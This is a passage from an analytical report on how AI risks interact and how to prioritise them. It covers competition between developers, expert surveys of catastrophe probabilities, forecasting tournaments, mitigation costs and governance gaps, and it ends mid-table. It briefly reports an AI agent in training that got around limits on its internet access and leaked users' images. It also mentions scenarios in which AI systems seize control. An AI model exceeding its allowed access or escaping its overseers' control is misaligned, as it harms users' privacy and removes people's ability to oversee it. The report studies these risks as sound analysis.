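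The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales says. It covers three possible pathways: a few people could gain extreme power, the most powerful groups could hand most decisions to AI, or AI systems could seize control. A society in crisis would be more vulnerable to all of them. For instance, leaders who distrusted one another might not agree that an AI system was dangerous until it was too late to stop it. If power were already concentrated, an AI system would also have fewer people to defeat. Bales mentions a similar explanation of why Spain conquered much of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was not.

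One difficulty with the model is that unrest and exhaustion make a state less capable, while a lasting dictatorship needs a very capable one. Bales replies that the leaders of a coup might take over a weakened state and make it stronger, or that some states might weaken while others grow stronger. Both are possible, but each adds another step that might not happen.

The model is a good reason to study interactions. It doesn't show that the total risk is higher than separate estimates suggest, and Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to explore further.

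### Competition as a shared driver

Competition between developers and between states is the main factor the risks have in common because it affects nearly all of them. It gives companies a reason to shorten safety tests, spend less on security and make chatbots harder to stop using. It pushes employers to automate jobs before their rivals do, and armies to let software make decisions that people used to make.

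A simple game with invented numbers shows why even companies that want to be cautious find it difficult. Two AI companies share a market worth 10 points. If both are cautious or both hurry, they get 5 points each. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that hurries also adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both would lose 20 points, an expected loss of 2 points each.

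| | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A is one point better off if it hurries, and the same is true of B. So both hurry and get 1 point each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been cautious. If A alone promised to be cautious, it would fall from 1 point to 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

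With these numbers, caution becomes the better choice once each company would lose more than 30 points in a disaster. At 40 points, for example, the expected loss from each company that hurries would be 4 points instead of 2. Against a cautious rival, A would then get 5 points for caution and 4 for speed. Against a hasty one, it would get –2 for caution and –3 for speed, so caution would be better in both cases.

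Harm to everyone else does not appear in the table, so it doesn't affect the companies' choices unless a law makes them pay for it. In the original game, a fine of 2 points for hurrying would be enough to make both companies cautious.

Governments face similar incentives, but they compete for military advantage rather than market share, and no higher authority can fine them. They would have to agree on limits and find a way to check that everyone was keeping to them. Martin adds in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that AI may make the future seem all-or-nothing, which would raise the stakes of any conflict between great powers.

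### What developers have done under pressure

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause commitment fits the game well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

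Competition was only one reason for Anthropic's change. The company also found that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the protections it had planned for later models might also be impossible without help from governments or other companies.

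Some evidence suggests that competition can also encourage safety measures. Anthropic hoped its first policy, in 2023, would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed to improve their safeguards. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

OpenAI also slowed its own work in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from stricter security. It also reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and stricter requirements were still slowing its releases in November,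 according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The game can partly explain these delays, because OpenAI had begun to suffer some of the harm from its own failures. The August measures followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early signs that a coming model might have critical cyberattack abilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another incident, in which an AI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images. It also describes a six-week delay to a training run at Anthropic, and the company said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's delays that a developer will sometimes wait without being forced to.

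All the known delays lasted weeks or months, though, and a company can accept a short delay more easily than an indefinite one. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for a law to slow the most advanced AI development. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for such rules, but so would market leaders who wanted to make it harder for newcomers to compete, which makes the details of any rule very important.

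### Why dependence changes the total

If risks share a driver, treating them as unrelated gives the wrong combined probability. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The 10% is a round number suggested by Saeri and colleagues' survey of specialists in AI risk, who were not proven forecasters.

Suppose there are 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one is about 85%. If they always happen together, the chance of at least one is 10%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the overall chance depends on how the risks are assumed to be related, which people often leave unstated.

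If the risks share a cause, the result falls between these two. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense race between developers, and each risk has an 18% chance if there is a race and a 2% chance if there isn't, which still averages 10%. Suppose also that the risks are otherwise independent.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
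| They overlap as little as possible | 100% | 0% |
| They are independent | 85% | 3% |
| They share a driver | 64% | 11% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

The average number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every row. A shared driver makes it less likely that at least one catastrophe happens, but nearly four times as likely that five or more happen in the same period. The low figure in the last row is not reassuring, because it means a 10% chance of 18 catastrophes together, which would leave very little capacity to respond to any of them.

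The example also shows why it is worth trying to prevent a shared driver directly. Eliminating one of the 18 risks would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe from 64% to 63%, while preventing the race would reduce it to about 30%. These results depend on the invented figures of 18% and 2%, and nobody knows the real ones.

### Interaction figures without data

Knowing how strongly each risk affects every other would be useful, but there are very many combinations. The 24 categories of the MIT repository form 276 pairs, or 552 if each direction is counted separately, such as the effect of disinformation on cyberattacks and the reverse. They also form 2,024 groups of three.

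*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a more modest method, in which assessors consider an AI system's features in pairs, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of a field. They ask whether each pair opens a new route to harm, amplifies an existing risk or changes its nature. For larger groups, the paper recommends collecting known and imagined threats instead of working through every combination. The method can reveal dangers that people had missed, but it can't measure how large they are.

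*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries. There is little or no historical data on rare and severe events, and researchers have done little to establish how well expert judgement can make up for that.

Readers should therefore distrust any published coefficient for an interaction, such as a claim that disinformation multiplies the risk of a coup by 1.2, unless it comes with an account of the observations behind it. Small errors in such figures grow quickly when a model multiplies them together. Ten multipliers of 1.2 raise a risk about 6-fold, while ten of 1.5 raise it about 58-fold, and no existing evidence could show which is closer to the truth. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put their pathways into one universal equation, because the factors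 that matter differ between pathways. Anyone who does use guessed coefficients should at least show how the result changes when every guess is set to 1, meaning no interaction.

### When remedies conflict

Bales tentatively suggests concentrating on preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to respond to problems. Remedies for other risks can make it harder to prevent such concentrations of power.

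Monitoring is the clearest case of how guarding against one risk can increase another. An AI company that watches for people trying to build biological weapons may stop an attack, but it has to read private conversations. Martin describes how surveillance needed against dangerous groups could spread to other purposes, or how a temporary surveillance state could become permanent. Martin rates the plausibility of a stable worldwide tyranny as low, though the rating rests on intuition.

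The conflict depends partly on how the monitoring works. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. In principle, a classifier can block an answer without recording who asked for it, but keeping no records lets an attacker keep trying until something gets through. A company could compromise by keeping only the flagged conversations for a short time and giving them to the police only with a court order. A government could still add political topics to the list of things to flag. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is less intrusive than reading chats because it affects only the few people who buy DNA.

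Restricting access to powerful models creates a different conflict. If only a few companies and government agencies can use the strongest models, terrorists can't, but those few gain exclusive access that could help them seize power. *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's essay for OpenAI, contains both sides of this problem. It states that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

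The two positions are compatible if the rule limits what anyone may build instead of who may build it. A capability cap on every developer would give the followers time to catch up with the leader, while a licence that only three companies could afford would protect those companies' lead.

A cap requires a metric, however, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also did not explain who would enforce the limits. An inspector who could halt any company's training would have a great deal of power too, and would need supervision by people the government could not easily replace.

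Some conflicts will remain however well people design the rules. In those cases, it makes sense to prefer the measure that people can undo. A legislature can relax an access restriction that gives a few companies too much influence, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Lawmakers could also set restrictions and monitoring powers to expire unless renewed. But an expiry date is a weak safeguard if officials can carry on without renewal, as American agencies can for months after Section 702 lapses.

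## Estimating which risks are worst

When remedies conflict, the choice between them depends partly on which risk is worse. To compare the risks, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 categories in the MIT repository on a single scale.

### How the experts made their estimates

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings alongside comments and could revise their answers. The comments were unsigned, so nobody could defer to a famous colleague. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

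Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the five years to September 2030. An expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 35 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The published chance of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts put on catastrophic harm.

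They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
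|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether they cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

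Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The five risks with the highest average severity differ from the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. AI misalignment is not in the top five, although its chance of causing a catastrophe, about 17%, is higher than that of false information, which is. Average severity scores the levels of harm from 1 to 5, in equal steps, so a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, such as 50 casualties, averages 3. A risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing more than a million people also averages 3. For anyone mainly worried about disasters, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide.

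The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. They are also wide enough that the order of the first four risks could be due to chance in which experts took part.

An average can also hide disagreement. In a hypothetical survey where four in five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the rest put it at 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, although most of the experts thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in their study disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

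### Deaths and dollars on the same scale

The experts had to fit ten kinds of harm into the same five levels. Two of the ten were physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
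| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

One way to test such a scale is with the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly that value.

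If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe. A $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which rank only as severe on the scale. A war that killed 900,000 people would also rank below a $100 billion loss.

This makes it hard to compare economic risks with lethal ones. Suppose everyone who rated inequality and unemployment was thinking of a $100 billion loss, and everyone who rated weapons and cyberattacks was thinking of a million deaths. With mitigations, the two pairs of risks have almost the same chance of catastrophe, at 11% and 12%. But the expected harm would be $11 billion for the first pair and, at $10 million per death, $1.2 trillion for the second, more than 100 times as much. Nobody knows what the experts had in mind, so the true ratio could be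 much smaller or larger.

The scale's wording adds to the confusion. It describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, and Hurricane Katrina cost more. An expert who relied on that description would have given a much lower probability than one who relied on the dollar figure.

Losses can also reach the threshold without any single disaster. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so a steady, familiar harm could count as a catastrophe. This may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%.

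Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss falls under no level. They argue that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks. Separate questions about deaths and money would have helped, though they would have lengthened an already long survey.

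News reports mostly leave out these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions" and only later mentions that a financial loss would also count.

The "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophe in a University of Queensland press release (2026) applies to each of 18 separate risks, although the release presents it as the probability for AI as a whole. The researchers did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 happens, which can't be lower than the highest single estimate, 21.5%.

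### Who answered, and what they pictured

People who study a danger for a living may be more worried about it than others. The researchers invited 826 experts by email or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. Nearly 80% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people worked at a leading AI company.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than proven forecasters. They chose specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that the results agree "within an order of magnitude" with forecasting platforms, but this is weak reassurance because estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet that standard.

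One result suggests that specialists don't always exaggerate the dangers they study. When the researchers asked the whole panel to choose the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them, overreliance on AI came eighth. Among the people who rated its severity, it came only 20th. The two questions differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

The scenarios were vague. For example, "pragmatic mitigations" could mean a few company policies to one expert and strict new laws to another. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much. They accept that this makes comparisons between the scenarios less reliable.

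The experts' probabilities may also include risk that would exist without AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause. If they would hardly change, AI might only have become associated with risks that existed anyway. Suppose the chance of some attack is 10% without AI and 12% with it. AI adds two percentage points, but an expert who expects the attackers to use AI might still answer 12%.

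A panellist gave a medical example of the same problem. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants. The harm looks different if the alternative is an expensive test that those patients' insurance might not cover. Saeri and colleagues defined business as usual but did not ask for a comparison with a world without AI, so their figures don't measure how much risk AI adds.

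### Experts against superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts on AI, nuclear war and biological risks competed with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers' summary is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These were the median estimates for 2100:

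| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | About 3% | 0.38% |

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel in their own Delphi study gave 21.5% for a single risk, which is at least 60 times as high. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in the Delphi study, and did not count financial loss alone.

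The difference in thresholds could account for much of the gap. If the chance of a disaster were inversely proportional to its size, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would imply about a 0.03% chance of 800 million. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of the size, the chance would be about 0.8%. Most of the tournament range lies between those figures. There is no particular reason to think either rule holds for AI, but they show that the two sets of numbers don't necessarily contradict each other.

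The experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions, so their different estimates reflect real disagreement. They disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Participants later suggested some mundane reasons. Discussion took place in written comments, and one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week. Another wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn.

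Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. One reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

Worried participants tended to argue from what advanced AI might be able to do, while sceptics argued from how rarely predicted disasters have happened. Evidence from the next few years may not settle their disagreement about the end of the century, because the most and least worried participants made largely similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions.

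The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it only covers predictions of up to two years, and nobody has a record of accurate predictions about events 80 years away. Participants who were best at guessing what others would predict gave lower estimates of risk. But one reader noted that some of the strongest groups in a later forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though the reader admitted the sample was very small.

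### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the public how likely extinction is. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages.

Percentages may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. The version with odds also seems to have included examples of very unlikely events, which alone could have lowered the answers. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to thinking about probability. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them than for the public and still matter a great deal.

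The experts in the Delphi study divided 100% among five severity levels for each risk. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed options tend to favour equal shares, which here would be 20% each. This tendency could have inflated the estimated chance of catastrophe for every risk. Saeri and colleagues did not test for it, but a repeat of the survey could, by splitting the lower levels into more options for half of the experts.

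Risk estimates depend on what a question asks about as well as its format. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In its third survey, half of the respondents answered 5% or more. But the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording.

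Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but declined because he thought its questions assumed an existential threat. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

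Researchers at University College London instead used an open question, asking AI researchers what worried them most about AI. More than 4,000 in over 90 countries answered. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not the usual answer. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

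In public debate, people often quote a risk estimate without the question it answers. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed as people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

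Predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check than predictions about extinction, and most have underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also revised their forecasts quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Cotra's forecast, made in January 2026, also underestimated the pace of progress and was out of date by March.

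These errors weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since someone who expects slow progress will usually expect less danger this century. They don't show that the high estimates are right, because a forecast of harm also depends on who would misuse a system, how well defences work and whether people react in time.

The Delphi estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026. Some of the experts might now give higher figures, but more powerful models have also prompted new precautions, so it isn't obvious how the ranking would change.

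### A rough order, not a set of frequencies

These problems affect some of the study's results less than others. Three risks are among the five most severe and stay above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. They are also among the five risks that the whole panel chose most often as a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. The same people answered all the questions, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that one badly worded scale put these risks near the top.

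The percentages are summaries of expert belief, as Saeri and colleagues describe them, and can't be treated as frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which the Delphi study can't provide. Even if every estimate were correct, there could easily be no catastrophe by 2030, particularly if the risks share a cause. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that the figures show what experts think is "worth paying attention to now".

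MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses the figures to argue for action, on the grounds that most established risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". For lethal risks, this argument can hold even if the estimate is much too high. If the true chance of a million deaths were 1% instead of 10%, the expected toll would still be 10,000 lives. But a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which a large country might reasonably accept.

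## Choosing preventive work from a risk catalogue

A country that could tolerate an expected loss of $1 billion might still want to reduce it if the remedy is cheap. Suppose spending $100 million would halve the loss. That would avert $500 million, or $5 for each dollar spent. If another risk has an expected loss of $10 billion, and spending $5 billion would reduce it by only a tenth, that would avert $1 billion, or 20 cents per dollar. A dollar spent on the smaller risk therefore averts 25 times as much expected loss.

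### What the next dollar achieves

The quantity to compare is the expected loss averted per unit of cost. To calculate it, multiply the fall in the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss, then divide by the cost of the measure. Several properties of a risk affect the answer:

- Tractability is how much a given amount of effort lowers the risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophe nobody knows how to prevent may call for a different response, such as a halt to development, from a moderate risk that is easy to fix.
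- Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing. The cheapest measures usually come first, so extra money tends to achieve less in a crowded field. If each doubling of spending lowers a risk by one percentage point, a field that spends $10 million needs another $10 million for the next point, while a field that spends $1 billion needs another $1 billion.
- Reversibility is whether people can repair the harm afterwards. A dictatorship that lasts a century does more damage than one that lasts a year, so irreversible harms enter the calculation with a larger loss.
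- Timing matters because a measure averts nothing until it is in place. One that halves a risk but takes four years to set up averts only a tenth of the harm expected over five years, if the danger is the same every year.

Neglect can also be a bad sign, since a field may be empty because nobody has found anything that works.

### A worked ranking

The surveyed experts put the chance of catastrophe at 18.0% for power centralisation and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. They estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance by about 7 percentage points for power centralisation and about 10 for competitive dynamics. If both catastrophes were equally bad and the mitigations cost the same, work on competitive dynamics would prevent more harm.

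Saeri and colleagues did not ask what mitigations would cost or which ones would work, so the costs here are invented. The example also treats each fall as the work of a single measure, although the experts had a whole package in mind:

- A testing rule that binds every developer lowers the risk from competition by 10 points and costs $10 billion.
- Independent checks on how governments and companies use AI lower the risk from power centralisation by 7 points and cost $5 billion.
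- Public inspectors inside every leading developer look for both rushed releases and secret use by insiders. They lower the risk from competition by 6 points and the risk from power centralisation by 3, and cost $6 billion.

The table gives the percentage points averted per $1 billion.

| Assumptions | Testing rule | Independent checks | Inspectors | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Inspectors |
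| Every measure costs $6 billion | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.50 | Testing rule |
| Half of the inspectors' effect on power centralisation is double counting | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.25 | Independent checks |
| A power catastrophe is twice as bad, so its points count double | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.00 | Independent checks |
| Independent checks lower the risk by only 4 points | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.50 | Inspectors |

The testing rule beats the independent checks only if it costs less than about 1.4 times as much (10 ÷ 7). Under different reasonable assumptions, each of the three measures can rank first or below another. But the inspectors never rank last, so they would suit someone who can't determine the costs.

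The double counting in the third row could happen if one company came to dominate through a race between developers. The same catastrophe would then appear under both risks, so preventing it would look like preventing two catastrophes.

The difference between a 10-point fall and a 7-point fall is weak evidence that competitive dynamics are easier to deal with than power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some estimates may have fallen further because experts thought those risks more tractable, mitigations were already under way, or a higher starting figure left more room to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit here, since competitive dynamics started lower. But only 68 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralisation, so a three-point difference could be due to chance. One panellist gave a reason to expect power centralisation to persist, which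 is that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

### Placing barriers along a pathway

A category such as "cyberattacks" is too broad to show where a measure would work. It helps to draw one pathway through it, step by step, and ask what could stop each step. Here is an invented case in which criminals use AI to attack a hospital:

| Step | Possible barrier | Who could provide it |
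|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model that can exploit software flaws | Tests before release, and limits on what the model will do | Developer |
| A criminal group obtains the model | Customer checks, and protection of the model's weights | Developer, cloud company |
| The group gets into the hospital's network | Fast patching | Software vendors, hospital |
| The group locks the patient records | Separate networks and offline backups | Hospital |
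| Doctors can't treat patients safely | Paper procedures, and agreements to transfer patients | Hospital, health ministry |

Suppose criminal groups that don't yet have the model plan 100 such attacks a year, and the barriers at the last four steps each stop half of the attempts that reach them. About 6 attacks a year would then harm patients (100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Halving the share of attempts that gets past any one barrier would halve that number, so it makes sense to choose the barrier that is cheapest to improve.

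The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one stolen administrator password defeats both the network protections and the backups, they count as one barrier, and the number of harmful attacks doubles to about 12.

Early barriers can reduce many risks at once. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so safeguards on the model can reduce all three. They add that measures by users may come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harms. But a developer's safeguards do little once criminals have an open-weight model of similar strength. Offline backups help whichever model the attackers use, and even if they use no AI.

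### Two ways to analyse a pathway

Engineers have developed more formal methods for this. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each sequence of events is and how much harm it would do. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to calculate the chance of damage to a reactor core. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is instead used to find ways the people and machines controlling a process could fail to keep it safe.

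| | Probabilistic risk assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | How likely is each route to harm, and how bad would it be? | Which actions, or failures to act, could make the system unsafe? |
| What it needs | Failure rates or defensible estimates, and a record of every assumption | A map of who controls what, and what information each controller receives |
| What it produces | Risk estimates that people can compare | Unsafe actions, their possible causes and rules to prevent them |
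| Main weakness for AI | Little relevant data on rare disasters | No probabilities, so it can't rank risks by itself |

An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains that this method doesn't work for a neural network, which has no separate parts with known failure rates. A model's behaviour also changes as developers retrain it, and the model may fail in ways its designers never considered.

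The paper therefore recommends broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Suppose assessors put the chance of an accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the deaths it would cause between 10,000 and 100,000. The expected toll is then between 10 and 1,000 deaths. Assessors can use a range that wide to tell a grave risk from a trivial one, but not to rank two risks that differ by a factor of three.

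STPA is more useful when harm could occur without anything breaking. Barrett and colleagues apply it to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Suppose such an agency requires an analyst to confirm every flag. The agents flag 5,000 messages a day, as configured, and the analysts approve nearly all of them because they have only seconds for each. No component has failed, yet nobody is really controlling who comes under suspicion. An analysis of component failures could miss this, but STPA would involve checking whether the analysts have the time and information to reject a flag.

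Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple system in normal operation. The framework doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or systems with no single controller. They leave open whether it would work for artificial general intelligence.

Chin matches traditional techniques to risks that unfold in a straight line and STPA to risks with feedback loops and cascades. The methods also work well in sequence. An analyst can use STPA to find the pathways and then put rough probabilities on the ones that seem most serious.

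### What developers already have to manage

The next dollar also depends on what other institutions already do. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them to assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
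- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the code's text in *AI Act Documents*, each signatory commits to creating a safety framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date.

On 2 August, the European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

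Company frameworks cover similar risks. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the first three threats on the EU's list as matters of consensus, though it calls loss of control "advanced autonomous behavior". Harmful manipulation is not part of that consensus, although Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025.

Neither list names job loss, surveillance or concentration of power. These risks fall mostly to labour and tax ministries, data-protection authorities, competition regulators, courts and legislatures. This division makes some sense because a developer can test whether its model helps people grow a virus but can't run an unemployment system.

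*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 laws, policies and other instruments on how well they address 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. Franklin argues that company frameworks are strongest where safety helps the company keep expanding, and that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration.

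The low average makes the gap look larger than it is, because a rule about biological weapons is not meant to address unemployment. A better test would be whether each risk has at least one instrument that covers it well.

### Measuring the gaps

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 documents from CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and policies. A language model rated how well each document covers the repository's 24 categories of risk. The security of AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency had the most documents. Power centralisation, environmental harm and risks from interactions between AI systems were among the five categories with the fewest.

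*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at 684 US federal documents from the same archive. "Good coverage" means that a document describes specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph. The table lists the paper's counts beside the survey's estimates for business as usual.

| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
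|---|---|---|---|
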